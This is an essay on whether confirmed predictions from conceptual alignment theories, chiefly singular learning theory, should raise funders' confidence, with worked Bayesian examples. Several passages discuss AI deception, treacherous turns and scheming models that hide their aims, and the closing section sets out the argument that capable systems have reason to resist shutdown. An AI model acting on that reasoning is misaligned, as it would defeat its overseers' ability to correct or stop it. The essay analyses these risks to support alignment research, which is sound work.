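# Testable predictions from conceptual alignment theories, and whether confirming them should raise funders' confidence

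## How a theory of alignment comes to be tested on today's networks

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, including systems far more capable than today's. Most of this work is experimental. Researchers train a model, change something, and measure what the model then does. A smaller part of the field produces conceptual alignment theories, which are theories about how AI systems learn, form goals or fail. Researchers develop these theories mainly through mathematics or argument and intend them to guide alignment work.

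Philanthropists and governments fund much of the work on alignment theory, which is awkward to evaluate because the theories concern machines that nobody has built. Theorists can typically show funders only a more modest result, one on a small neural network that their theory led them to expect. How much such a result should raise a funder's confidence depends on the many steps that connect it to the theory.

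### Why the direct test is out of reach

Researchers can't test a theory about superintelligence (AI that outperforms people at nearly every mental task) by building one and watching what it does. As Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) explain in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, nobody can safely put a very advanced AI in a position to do serious harm just to see whether it does any. Researchers instead study proxies, such as tests of honesty, small models with a deliberately implanted flaw, and probes of a network's internal activity. They then have to judge how much the proxy reveals about superintelligence.

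Other sciences also make leaps of this kind, but later experiments usually expose the bad ones. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light waves travelled through a medium called the luminiferous aether. The Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905 led physicists to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) doubt that alignment can count on the same correction, because an overly optimistic verdict could lead a developer to release a misaligned system before anyone catches the mistake.

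*All technical alignment plans are steps in the dark* argues that theoretical work is also work on a proxy. Theorists can reason about superintelligence without having one, but they reason from a picture of the world drawn from experience, which includes no superintelligent AI. As part of the remedy, the essay proposes building theoretical models of what will happen when an AI gains some new capability, checking them against past systems, and accumulating a record of good predictions.

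*Can we safely automate alignment research?* (Carlsmith, 2025) sorts research by how people evaluate it. In what it calls normal science, evaluators can ask whether the mathematics is right, whether a hypothesis fits the data and what new, testable predictions it makes. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or futurism, they can do little except think hard, and Carlsmith considers humanity's record there much weaker. A checkable prediction is therefore also attractive because it seems to move a theory of alignment from the second group into the first, though it may move only the part of the theory closest to the experiment.

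### The theories

Four bodies of theory have produced most of the predictions at issue.

- Singular learning theory (SLT) is Sumio Watanabe's mathematical theory of Bayesian learning in models where many parameter settings give the same behaviour. The research organisation Timaeus applies it to alignment, with the aim of understanding how structure develops inside a network during training.
- Shard theory holds that reinforcement leaves an agent with many separate influences on its decisions, each active in particular contexts. These influences are the shards.
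- Computational mechanics is a framework from physics for working out what a system has to keep track of in order to predict a sequence as well as possible. Alignment researchers use it to predict how a network arranges that information internally.
- Learned-optimisation theory concerns the possibility that a trained network itself pursues a goal, its mesa-objective, and that this goal differs from the one its developers trained it on.

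### From theory to grant

Between any of these theories and a cheque there lies a chain of roughly this form:

core theory + auxiliary assumptions → derived prediction → measurement on a small network → inference back to the theory → inference to a benefit for safety → funding decision

The auxiliary assumptions are easy to overlook. They are claims outside the theory without which nothing measurable follows from it. The psychologist Meehl (1990), in *Why Summaries of Research on Psychological Theories Are Often Uninterpretable*, wrote the first part of the chain as a formula:

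T · A₁ · A₂ · Cₚ · Cₙ → (O₁ ⊃ O₂)

T is the theory and the A's are auxiliary assumptions. Cₚ is the clause "other things being equal", and Cₙ is the claim that the experimenters set things up as they describe. The dots mean "and". If everything on the left holds, wherever we observe O₁ we will also observe O₂.

For SLT, the A's include two substantial assumptions. SLT's theorems describe an idealised Bayesian learner, whereas developers train networks by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the parameters a little at a time to reduce error. To test the theory, a researcher has to assume that SGD resembles the idealised learner in the relevant respects, and that the available procedure measures the quantity in the theorems. The researcher can then derive a prediction, for instance that a measure of the network's complexity will shift when the network acquires a new ability, and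 test it by training a small network.

If the shift is missing, something on the left of Meehl's formula must be false, but we can't determine what by logic alone. Astronomers faced this problem in 1919, when two expeditions photographed a solar eclipse to test Einstein's prediction that the sun would bend passing starlight by 1.75 arcseconds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), both expeditions produced a result in Einstein's favour, but one also produced a result against. The astronomers kept the theory and blamed an auxiliary assumption, rejecting the unfavourable result on the ground that the sun's heat had damaged a mirror. Philosophers still argue over whether this was justified.

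Meehl also argues that few derivations of predictions from theories are fully rigorous, even in physics, and that almost none are in the softer parts of psychology. Theorists rely on steps that seem obvious but would need extra premises if written out. Deciding what would count as a "shard" inside a real network is one such step.

The experiment does not test the later steps in the chain. A correct theory of how small networks learn could still be of no help with superintelligence. Resolution, a nonprofit that researchers from Timaeus and UK AISI founded in 2026, acknowledges in its launch announcement that singular learning theory (SLT) might identify when in training intervention does most to shape behaviour, but not which interventions are right. The founders look to another line of research for that.

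The last step is the funding decision. Five funders matter most here. The figures for the first four come from the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a 2026 digest that describes its numbers as often best guesses.

- Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy (a name that led some journalists to take it for part of OpenAI), gives away mainly the money of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz and is by far the largest AI safety funder, with about $400 million in 2025.
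- The Survival and Flourishing Fund runs grant rounds with money from the investor Jaan Tallinn, and gave about $35 million in 2025.
- The Long-Term Future Fund, which began in 2017 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism, makes grants of $5,000 to $200,000 to individuals, independent researchers and new projects.
- Manifund is an open platform that publishes everything and lets its regrantors, individuals with a budget to give away, decide independently of one another; it made 234 grants in 2025 worth about $6 million.
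- UK AISI runs the Alignment Project, an international programme with £27 million in funding, which chose its first 60 projects from more than 800 applications.

Funders consider many things besides the evidence for a theory. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, its reviewers first assessed every submission for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the capability of the team. A confirmed prediction could help an applicant on several of these criteria, including team capability, without making anyone more confident that the theory is true. Decisions can also be quick. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports that the grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation.

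### Prediction, accommodation and preregistration

"The theory predicted this" can mean more than one thing. In the older philosophical usage, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces, a consequence of a theory counted as a prediction if nobody had verified it when the theorist constructed the theory, and as an accommodation if somebody had. Later philosophers cared less about when a result became known and more about whether the theorist used it to build the theory. Astronomers knew about the odd drift in Mercury's orbit long before general relativity, but if Einstein did not use that fact in building the theory, its success with Mercury looks like more than a fit to old data. Here, accommodation means fitting a theory to a result that is already known.

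For example, a medical researcher makes a prediction when she announces that a new treatment will lower blood pressure and then runs a trial, which confirms it. A second researcher measures five health outcomes, finds that only sleep has improved, and then works out why the treatment should affect sleep. This is accommodation, and it is a legitimate source of ideas. The problem arises when a third researcher predicts only that the treatment "will improve health" and, after seeing that one of the five outcomes improved, decides that it was the relevant one all along. *The Preregistration Revolution* (Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues, 2017) uses this case to show how a vague prediction turns into an accommodation without the researcher noticing, because hindsight makes the result seem expected.

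A researcher preregisters a study by writing down the prediction or the analysis plan, usually in a public registry, before seeing the results. Ledgerwood's *The preregistration revolution needs to distinguish between predictions and analyses* points out that these are two different things. An alignment researcher could specify in full how to measure a network's complexity without committing to what the theory implies about it. The plan would limit the researcher's freedom to search the data for a favorable result, but it would leave open whether any result could have counted against the theory.

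A registry also lets outsiders see what researchers left unreported. Nosek and colleagues cite a sample of preregistered studies in which 70% of the published papers omitted at least one measured outcome. They concede that, when they wrote, the case for preregistration rested more on theory and correlational evidence than on experiments.

### What a success is worth

Bayes' rule makes the point about evidence exact. Write T for the theory and E for the observed result. P(T) is one's confidence in the theory beforehand, and P(E | T) is the probability of the result if the theory is true. Then confidence afterwards should be

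P(T | E) = P(E | T) × P(T) / [P(E | T) × P(T) + P(E | not T) × P(not T)]

Take a theory that a funder thinks 20% likely to be true, and that predicts some result with probability 0.9. The experiment comes out as predicted. If the result would have had probability 0.6 even were the theory false, the funder's confidence should rise to

(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.66 ≈ 27%

If it would have had probability 0.05, confidence should rise to

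(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.22 ≈ 82%

Under the theory, the result had the same probability in both cases, and the prediction was correct both times. The cases differ only in the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the theory is true divided by its probability if the theory is false. The ratio is 1.5 in the first case and 18 in the second.

So the number to argue about is the 0.6 or the 0.05, which depends on whether other explanations would also predict the observation. If most people who train neural networks would have bet on the result anyway, predicting it adds little support for the theory. A prediction should carry what Meehl called theoretical risk, meaning that the observation would be improbable without the theory. A forecast that one quantity will exceed another carries little risk, since it has roughly an even chance of being right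 by luck, while a forecast of a specific value, such as 1.75 arcseconds, is much riskier.

The same arithmetic applies to the trial with five outcomes. If a useless treatment has a 5% chance of seeming to improve any given outcome, independently of the others, the chance that it seems to improve at least one of the five is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Replacing 0.05 with 0.23 in the second calculation lowers the result from 82% to roughly 50%, so choosing the outcome afterwards removes more than half of the gain.

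Doubtful auxiliary assumptions mainly weaken the evidence that a failed prediction provides against a theory. Suppose the derivation needs three of them, each 80% likely and independent of the rest, so that all three hold about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). If they all hold, a true theory guarantees the result; otherwise, the result is only as likely as it would be if the theory were false. Success in the surprising case then raises the theory's probability from 20% to 73%, instead of 82%. Failure lowers it only to 11%, however risky the prediction looked. With the original figures, failure in the surprising case would have lowered it to about 3%.

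Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that all support the same reassuring conclusion but share an unnoticed assumption. In the terms used here, ten independent successes, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, would raise a theory's probability from 20% to about 94%. If all ten depend on the same assumption, they count as a single success and raise it only to 27%.

The argument so far concerns only whether the theory is true, but a funder of safety work wants a method that helps with superintelligent systems. Suppose a true theory has a one-in-ten chance of yielding such a method and a false theory has none. The surprising success then raises the chance of a useful method from 2% to about 8%, and the unsurprising one raises it to 2.7%. The one-in-ten figure is a guess about systems that nobody can yet experiment on.

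## The view that a confirmed prediction is strong evidence for the theory behind it

Some alignment theorists think a result on one small network can matter far beyond that network if someone first derived it from a general theory. The theory also makes predictions about networks that nobody has tested, and in their view, confirming one prediction is a reason to trust the others.

### Inductive strength

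Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who gave up a tenured post to work on SLT and later co-founded Resolution, made this case in an online exchange with a sceptic, who thought the SLT experiments had revealed nothing useful that ordinary tests of the same networks could not. Murfet rejected that standard and said the evidence should be judged by its "inductive strength", meaning the number of empirical conclusions it allows one to draw. He claimed that a fundamental theory that has passed experimental tests has far more inductive strength than experiments with no theory behind them, and that machine learning is full of one-off experiments whose accompanying explanations led to nothing further.

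If researchers find that a small language model learns in distinct stages, they have learned something about that model and perhaps about others like it. If they used singular learning theory (SLT) to predict those stages, the finding also supports the theory's other implications. Murfet holds that the same learning process is at work in training, fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) and in-context learning, where a model picks up a task from its prompt. If he is right, evidence from training also bears on fine-tuning and in-context learning.

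This is also why Timaeus first estimated the local learning coefficient (LLC), SLT's measure of how complex a network's solution is, in cases where it could check the answer by other means. It wanted to show that its estimates track something real.

The effect can be large. Take the earlier example of a funder who thinks a theory 20% likely to be true, and add an untested result, F, that has probability 0.9 if the theory is true and 0.05 if it is false. The funder should start by giving F a probability of

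0.9 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 22%

After the surprising success, which raised the theory to 82%, F rises to

0.9 × 0.82 + 0.05 × 0.18 ≈ 75%

An isolated experiment, with no theory to connect it to F, leaves the probability of F at 22%. Confirming an unsurprising prediction does little better, raising the probability of the theory only to 27% and therefore that of F only to 28%. Murfet's argument therefore works only for risky predictions. It also assumes that the confirmed prediction supports the parts of the theory on which F depends, which critics dispute. Murfet conceded that the practical benefits had yet to arrive.

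### Two filters against false progress

The founders of Resolution also argue for testing predictions as a way to run a laboratory. AI agents can now write and run experiments, and they have become good at mathematics, so a laboratory may soon produce candidate results much faster than its researchers can check them. This would make it hard to tell real progress from apparent progress. The founders propose a loop in which researchers build a theory to explain some experiments, derive predictions from it and test those in further experiments, so that theory and experiment act as two different types of filter.

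A second check helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. An experiment can mislead because the network was unusual or the measurement faulty, and a proof can mislead because its assumptions do not hold for real networks. Suppose AI agents propose 1,000 ideas, of which 50 are sound, and an experimental check passes 90% of the sound ideas and 20% of the unsound ones. Then 45 sound ideas and 190 unsound ones pass, so only 19% of those that pass are sound. If a theoretical check has the same error rates but independent errors, about 40 sound ideas and 38 unsound ones pass both checks, so slightly more than half are sound. If the theoretical check makes exactly the same mistakes as the experimental one, it removes no further ideas.

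Automation can make a prediction and its test less independent, because an AI model that both derives the prediction and writes the experiment may bring the same misunderstanding to each. Resolution plans to build tools that let a model check its work against a model from another family, which should help with errors the two families don't share.

The founders' slogan, "a proof is worth a thousand experiments", overstates the idea, and they qualify it themselves. Their theories and proofs will be simplified, so another experiment could still add confidence even after a formal proof. They also expect some mistakes to be very hard to catch, because so much of research depends on taste.

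### Risky predictions, novel facts and severe tests

Philosophers of science have argued for a century about why a successful prediction is impressive. In *Science: Conjectures and Refutations*, Karl Popper (1957) recalls describing a child's case to the psychologist Alfred Adler in 1919. Adler had not seen the child, but he immediately explained the case using his theory of inferiority feelings. When Popper asked how he could be so sure, Adler cited his thousandfold experience, and Popper replied that the new case presumably made it thousand-and-one-fold.

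Popper imagined one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it, and another who gives his life trying to save the child. Adler could attribute both acts to feelings of inferiority, and Freud's theory could also explain each. A theory that fits both acts equally well gains little support from either. Einstein's prediction about starlight was riskier, because everybody before him would have expected a different result, and a clear absence of the effect would have refuted his theory. Popper concluded that confirmations should count only when they come from risky predictions.

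Popper also argued that the mathematical probability of any theory is zero, whatever the evidence, and under Bayes' rule a probability that starts at zero stays there. A funder who wants to say that a confirmed prediction raises confidence in a theory can accept Popper's emphasis on risky predictions but has to reject this argument.

Imre Lakatos (1973), in *Science and Pseudoscience*, objected that scientists do not drop a theory just because facts contradict it, and proposed judging whole research programmes instead. A programme has a hard core, such as Newton's laws, and a "protective belt" of auxiliary hypotheses that its followers revise when something goes wrong. All programmes have anomalies, but in a progressive one the theory also leads to novel facts, which nobody had imagined or which rival programmes had ruled out. In a degenerating programme, theorists only adjust their theories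 to fit facts already known. Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to calculate when a comet would return, and it returned as predicted after both men had died. Lakatos held that no number of falling stones adds support to Newton's theory, but that a few "dramatic, unexpected, stunning predictions" are enough to tilt the balance in a programme's favour.

Lakatos also wanted critics to be lenient with young research programmes, which may need decades before they predict anything new. This advice is less useful to a funder who thinks, as Resolution's founders do, that superintelligence may arrive within a few years.

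The philosopher Deborah Mayo (2018) argues that data support a hypothesis only if the hypothesis agrees with them and would very probably have done worse on the test if it were false. *Error Statistics versus Bayes Factor Tests* (Mayo 2025) again ties the strength of the evidence to whether the test would probably have exposed a false hypothesis. This requirement resembles the demand for a high likelihood ratio, but it applies to the whole procedure, including how the researchers chose what to report.

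A researcher fails this test by tracking hundreds of quantities while a network trains and then reporting the one that moved at the right moment, for the same reason that the medical researcher failed it by picking one of five outcomes after seeing the results.

### Whether the date should matter

An old objection to giving predictions extra credit is that a theory and a result have the same logical relation whichever came first, and Bayes' rule contains no term for the date. Mayo (1996), in *Severe Tests and Novel Evidence*, quotes John Stuart Mill, who thought successful predictions "well calculated to impress the uninformed", and John Maynard Keynes, who called it "quite irrelevant" whether somebody proposes a hypothesis before or after examining its instances. Maher (1988), in *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*, lists Leibniz, Huygens, Whewell, Peirce, Duhem and Popper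 as supporters of giving predictions extra credit.

Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny particles in a fluid, is another good case for the objectors, besides Mercury's orbit. Scientists knew about it long before Einstein and Smoluchowski explained it, and still took it as significant evidence for their theory. Keynes thought predictions seem to be better evidence because a theorist who proposes a theory before the evidence is in usually has other reasons for it, and those reasons supply the extra support.

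Many defenders of prediction now accept that whether a theory came before the evidence doesn't matter in itself. They argue that it indicates something else, chiefly how freely the theorist could have adjusted the theory to fit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with Patrick Maher's coin example. One person watches 99 tosses, recites the results and adds that the next toss will be heads. Another writes down all 100 results in advance and gets the first 99 right. Both now hold the same theory, supported by the same 99 results, yet most people would trust only the second person about toss 100. The chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is (1/2)⁹⁹, or about 1.6 in 10³⁰, so this person almost certainly has a reliable method. This inference is consistent with Bayes' rule, since how somebody arrived at a theory can itself be evidence.

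The philosopher Marc Lange considered a version in which the 99 tosses strictly alternate between tails and heads. In that case it hardly matters who predicted the tosses and who watched them, because anyone can see the pattern. The advantage of prediction is greatest when outsiders cannot tell by looking at a theory whether it has found a real pattern or merely combined the known facts.

Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, make the danger precise. Real data contain noise, and a curve with enough bends will pass through every point, noise included, and then predict new points badly. This is overfitting. One standard guard against it, the Akaike Information Criterion, scores a model M as

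log Pr(Data | L(M)) − k

L(M) is the version of the model that fits the data best, and k is the number of adjustable parameters. A model with 3 parameters and a log-probability of −40 scores −43. A more flexible model with 12 parameters might fit better, with a log-probability of −35, but it would score −47 and should predict new data less well.

Hitchcock and Sober imagine two scientists with the same data. Penny builds her theory on part of the data and correctly predicts the rest, while Annie builds hers on all of it. An outsider who can compute both theories' scores doesn't also need to know which scientist made a prediction. If the outsider can't see how the theories were built, Penny's successful prediction is evidence that she did not overfit.

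Most conceptual theories of alignment are hard to check directly for overfitting. For example, nobody can count the adjustable parameters in the idea of a shard, or say how many definitions its proponents could have tried. Whether a prediction was made before the result was known is therefore one of the few clues a funder has. Douglas and Magnus (2013), in *State of the field*, point out that the overfitting argument strictly covers only the step from raw data to a pattern, such as from a tape-measure reading to the width of a desk, and not the step from a pattern to a theory. But they too defend the value of prediction, arguing that scientists never have complete knowledge and rarely state their theories perfectly.

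In *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, John Worrall argues that it makes no difference whether the theory or the result came first. His more direct check is whether the theorist needed the result to set a free parameter. For example, physicists can calculate the wavelength of sodium light from the light and dark fringes in a two-slit experiment. The fringes then support the version of the wave theory that includes that wavelength, but only for someone who already has grounds to accept the wave theory. If physicists use the same wavelength to correctly predict the result of a different experiment, the wave theory itself gains support. Likewise, a researcher who tunes an LLC estimator until its curve bends at a known stage of training has calibrated the estimator but has not yet tested SLT.

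Known facts can also be sound evidence for a claim. Mayo recounts that within a day of the World Trade Center bombing in 1993, people had made nineteen phone calls claiming responsibility, all after the first news reports. Within a week, investigators had used a number on a piece of wrecked chassis to identify the man who had rented the van. Both the callers and the investigators worked from known facts, but anyone could claim responsibility, guilty or not, whereas investigators would hardly have traced the number to that man if somebody else had rented the van.

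Predictions can also bias a test, because the experimenter knows what result the theorist hopes to see. Mayo thinks there is as much room for bias in interpreting and selecting results when testing a prediction as there is in fitting a hypothesis to old data. The risk is greater when the same group develops the theory and runs the experiments, as Murfet's did.

### What the view demands of a prediction

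These arguments give strong support only to predictions that meet strict conditions. One condition is that the prediction is actually derived from the theory, with the auxiliary assumptions written out. Murfet's inference from tested to untested cases depends on the premises that produced the prediction, so if a theory merely suggested an experiment, a good result does little to support the theory's other consequences.

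The theorist must also have recorded the prediction before the observation, in a dated document that names the quantity and the direction of change. In 2023, for example, Murfet used singular learning theory's formula for free energy, which combines error and complexity, to predict periods of training in which a network's error stays roughly level while its local learning coefficient falls. His group later noticed one such period in small language models and two in networks trained on linear regression.

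Finally, it must have been possible for the prediction to fail. As Murfet recounts it, he predicted that such periods should appear but did not say in which network or when in training, so one network without them would not have refuted him. The prediction would have been riskier if he had named a network, a stretch of training in which its LLC should fall, and another in which it should not.

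## The view that a confirmed prediction supports only a small part of the theory

The sceptic who argued with Murfet granted that singular learning theory (SLT) had made correct, non-trivial predictions, but still doubted that it would make AI safer. On this view, a successful prediction supports the claims researchers derived it from. A theory of alignment usually comes with the further claim that it will be useful, which the experiment may not test.

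### Correct and useful

The exchange took place in the comments on Olli Järviniemi's *Dialogue introduction to Singular Learning Theory* (2024). In the dialogue, Alice asks Bob how useful SLT is in practice, and Bob describes experiments on small networks. In one, researchers trained a 3-million-parameter language model and used the local learning coefficient (LLC), together with other measurements, to identify stages in its development. In another, networks that had memorised their training examples had a very different LLC from networks that had learned the general rule, so researchers could tell them apart without testing them on new problems.

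The sceptic, who admitted to low confidence and little familiarity with SLT, replied that ordinary experiments could have answered the questions in all of these cases. Anyone who wants to know when a small language model becomes good at something can test it at intervals during training. Safety researchers worry most about cases where nobody can run such a test, and Bob's examples were not among them. The sceptic later edited the comment to clarify that it was about usefulness, and agreed that the experiments helped show that SLT describes something real.

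One defender of SLT in the same discussion conceded much of this. The defender said that researchers had not yet used the theory to learn anything deep about a real trained model that they couldn't have learned by other means, and was unsure how the LLC could improve on testing a model's behaviour.

Murfet asked what would change the sceptic's mind, giving the example of experiments that verified non-trivial claims derived from SLT about how instruction fine-tuning or reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) shapes a finished model. The sceptic answered that interesting predictions in some case would change their view substantially, as would a notable improvement in predicting how models behave in use, even if only for a subset of cases.

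The second of these conditions is stricter than what Murfet proposed. If SLT correctly predicted that the LLC of certain components falls during RLHF, experiments would have verified a non-trivial claim about a method that developers use, but a developer would still not know whether the model will deceive its users.

The sceptic still thought that understanding SGD better was a good enough reason for some well-suited people to work on SLT, and that the level of investment in 2024 was perhaps a bit high but not crazy.

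### Which claim gets the credit

An experiment tests a theory and its auxiliary assumptions together, which philosophers call the Duhem–Quine problem, after the physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives one of Duhem's examples. The particle theory of light implied that light travels faster in water than in air, and the wave theory implied the reverse. Léon Foucault compared the two speeds experimentally and found that light travels faster in air. Duhem held that this refuted the whole system that Newton and his successors had built around light particles, but not the idea of light particles itself. He thought physicists could have built another particle theory to fit the result if they had cared to.

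Bayes' rule gives some guidance on which assumption to blame when a prediction fails. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's mechanics implied, astronomers doubted the assumption that there were only seven planets, and found Neptune in 1846. Suppose an astronomer was 90% sure of Newton's mechanics and, independently, 60% sure that there were only seven planets. Suppose also that the predicted orbit had probability 0.9 if both were right and 0.05 otherwise. The failed prediction should lower the astronomer's confidence in Newton's mechanics only to 81%, but in the seven planets to 23%. Astronomers later tried the same approach with Mercury, proposing an extra planet called Vulcan, but that time Newton's mechanics was at fault.

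A successful prediction similarly supports both the theory and the auxiliary assumption used to derive it. As before, the prediction has a 0.9 chance of succeeding if both are true and a 0.05 chance otherwise. If a funder initially thinks the theory is 20% likely and the assumption is 50% likely, a success raises those probabilities to 70% and 81%.

In SLT's case, the assumptions are nearly all that an experiment can test. Watanabe's results about Bayesian learning are already proven, but researchers can test whether they apply to real neural networks. For the results to apply, SGD must resemble Bayesian learning, and approximations that are exact only under ideal conditions, such as unlimited data, must hold well enough in practice. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* disputes that the approximations do. A confirmed prediction is therefore evidence that the mathematics describes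 the kind of network in the experiment. Extending this to a model a million times larger requires a further assumption.

### Adding a claim to a theory

The problem of irrelevant conjunction arises when someone adds an unrelated claim to a theory. Let T be "SLT describes how networks learn", and let X be "it will snow in London next Christmas Day". If T implies that a certain network will learn in stages, then so does "T and X", because adding a claim to a theory never removes its consequences. On the simplest account of evidence, a theory gains support whenever something it implies turns out to be true. Observing that the network learns in stages would then support "T and X" just as it supports T. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts this among the account's most frustrating implications.

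Bayes' rule doesn't solve the problem. In the earlier example of a surprising success, suppose the chance of snow is 10% whatever happens in the experiment.

| Statement | Before | After | Gain in percentage points | After ÷ before | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | 20% | 82% | 62 | 4.1 | 18 |
| X | 10% | 10% | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| T and X | 2% | 8.2% | 6.2 | 4.1 | 4.4 |

"T and X" has become four times as probable, although nobody has learned anything about the weather. Hawthorne and Fitelson (2004), in *Re-solving Irrelevant Conjunction with Probabilistic Independence*, accept that the evidence supports the conjunction, but argue that it supports T more strongly. *Bayesian Confirmation Philosophy and the Tacking Paradox* (2013) points out that this depends on how one measures support. The likelihood ratio gives the conjunction a smaller boost than T, but dividing the later probability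 by the earlier one gives both the same boost. The post calls that result disturbing, and expresses doubt that a smaller boost would solve the real problem anyway. Patrick Maher, in *Bayesianism and Irrelevant Conjunction* (online 2022), argues instead that the evidence does confirm the conjunction and that the contrary intuition is wrong.

If evidence for a theory always supported everything the theory implies, evidence for anything would be evidence for everything. For example, the stages support "T and X", where X is the claim that it will snow at Christmas. "T and X" implies X, so the stages would also be evidence of snow at Christmas. The same reasoning would apply to any other evidence and any other claim. Fitelson avoids this by denying that evidence for a combination of claims always supports each claim in it.

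Murfet's argument about inductive strength needs support to pass down in this way, from SLT to claims about systems that nobody has tested. Whether it does depends on how closely the parts of the theory are connected. If "networks learn in stages during training" and "fine-tuning works the same way" are independent claims, testing one provides no evidence about the other. Murfet thinks they are either both true or both false, because he holds that one learning process underlies both. That is a reasonable reply for fine-tuning, and researchers can check it. It doesn't extend to the claim that SLT will be useful, since no theorem about Bayesian learning implies that developers will be able to prevent deception.

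### From 2% to 8%

Now replace the snow with something a funder cares about, such as a method for catching deception early. The chance of a benefit through T is

P(T) × P(benefit | T)

With the earlier guess of 10% for the second factor, the surprising success raises this from 2% to about 8%.

This fourfold gain can change a funder's decision. Suppose a $1 million grant would pay for turning the theory into a method, if that is possible, and the funder values the method at $20 million. The grant's expected value was $400,000 before the experiment, well below its cost, and is about $1.6 million afterwards. So a funder can agree with the sceptic that the experiment did not show SLT to be useful and still have good reason to pay for the next step.

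But no further test of T alone can raise the chance of a benefit above 10%. A second success as surprising as the first would raise T from 82% to about 99%, but would raise the chance of a benefit only from 8.2% to 9.9%. A project that cost the same and had a 15% chance of producing an equally valuable method would remain the better choice, however many more stages SLT correctly predicted.

The calculation also assumes that a false theory is useless, which is too strict. Astronomers found Neptune using Newton's mechanics, which is false. If SLT has a 2% chance of yielding a useful method even when T is false, confirming the prediction raises the total chance of a benefit from 3.6% to 8.5%, a little more than double. That chance would still be only 10% if T were certain to be true.

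Once the probability of T has reached 82%, even weak evidence about usefulness raises the overall chance of a benefit more than strong evidence for T does. For example, a result might leave the probability of T unchanged but be three times as likely if the theory leads to a benefit as if it does not. That result would raise the chance of a benefit given T from 10% to 25%, and the overall chance from 8% to about 20%. Before the first experiment, when the probability of T was 20%, the same result would have raised the overall chance from 2% to 5%.

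### What would raise the 10%

Much of the disagreement between Murfet and the sceptic is about this figure, the chance of a benefit if T is true. Murfet remarked that to a mathematician like him, SLT had already come 99% of the way down from the theoretical stratosphere, and the remaining distance did not look like much of an obstacle. Somebody with that outlook might put the figure at 60%, in which case the surprising success would raise the overall chance of a benefit from 12% to 49%. The sceptic was more doubtful at the outset that better understanding leads to better safety, and thought this disagreement would be hard to resolve because it rested on messy heuristics about how progress in deep learning happens.

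In the podcast interview *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory* (AXRP, 2024), Hoogland, who works at Timaeus, hopes that a better-developed SLT will show when a model's evaluation results predict its behaviour after release. He also hopes it will help to detect a model that is planning a treacherous turn, in which it would behave well until it had a chance to turn on its developers. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*, a catalogue whose compilers spent about an hour on each entry, summarises the reasoning behind Timaeus's work: structures leave traces as they form in a network, and intervening after training may be hopeless, so researchers should try to catch deceptiveness and other dangerous traits early.

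A funder can estimate each step of this plan separately. Suppose that, if T is true, there is a 50% chance that researchers can measure the LLC well enough in very large models. If they can, suppose there is a 50% chance that deceptiveness leaves a trace they can find, and then a 40% chance that finding it helps developers more than ordinary testing would. Multiplying these gives the plan a 10% chance of success if T is true. An experiment that established the second step would double that chance to 20%.

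The sceptic doubted that second step in particular. On this view, dangerous behaviours are probably spread across a large share of a network's parameters, and the network probably learns them gradually or through a huge number of tiny transitions. A method that captured only a third of the effect would not be good enough.

Murfet argues that many different networks can reach the same low error and high safety scores, and that developers need to know which of them has learned what they intended. Researchers could build a good test from this problem by fine-tuning 100 pairs of models so that both models in each pair get the same scores on standard safety tests. They could then use the LLC and a rule fixed in advance to predict which model in each pair would behave worse in unfamiliar situations, before running those situations. Guessing would get about 50 pairs right, and the chance of getting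 70 or more right by luck is less than 1 in 10,000. Because the standard tests could not tell the paired models apart, a success would also show that the LLC provides information those tests miss.

Researchers could also test how the timing of training matters. Murfet expects that components whose LLC has risen and then fallen will resist change from further training. Researchers could give the same safety training to some copies of a model before the fall and to others after it, then compare how long the effects last. If the effects of the earlier training last longer, that would help developers decide when to intervene. Murfet also wondered whether neural networks might have an equivalent of Yamanaka factors, the proteins that return adult cells to a flexible, stem-cell-like state. Such a technique might let developers change a model deeply even late in training.

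These experiments would provide less evidence about scheming, in which a model hides its aims and works against the people studying it. The sceptic pointed out in 2024 that researchers had no scheming model whose internals they could examine, so it was hard to build realistic tests of methods that rely on internals. Other failures are easier to study because researchers should be able to measure them directly and see how well a method works against them. The first evidence that SLT is useful will therefore probably come from these more ordinary failures, and applying that evidence to a scheming model would require yet another auxiliary assumption.

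## The view that present-day networks are the wrong test for conceptual work

Some theorists expect very capable AI systems to differ from today's in the respects that matter for safety, so they consider a theory's record on today's networks a poor guide to whether it is right. On this view, successful experiments on those networks can't support a theory any more than failed ones can count against it.

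### Behaviour that appears only above a threshold

Nate Soares (2022), in *A central AI alignment problem*, predicts that some AI system will eventually work well enough far outside its training situations to master physics, bioengineering and psychology. He calls this the "sharp left turn", and he expects the system's alignment to fail at the same time. His main analogy is evolution. Natural selection favoured apes that left more descendants, which gave them hunger and a liking for sex. Humans invented condoms and didn't adopt the goal of having more descendants, even after they became clever enough to pursue it directly.

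Soares thinks alignment does not improve along with capabilities. In his view, many different training tasks reward the same accurate, useful ways of thinking, so very different systems should converge on them. But systems could use that thinking for many different goals, and nothing comparable pushes them towards the goals their developers want. A capable system with almost any goal also has a reason to avoid shutdown, so better reasoning would work against any habit of accepting shutdown that it had learned in training.

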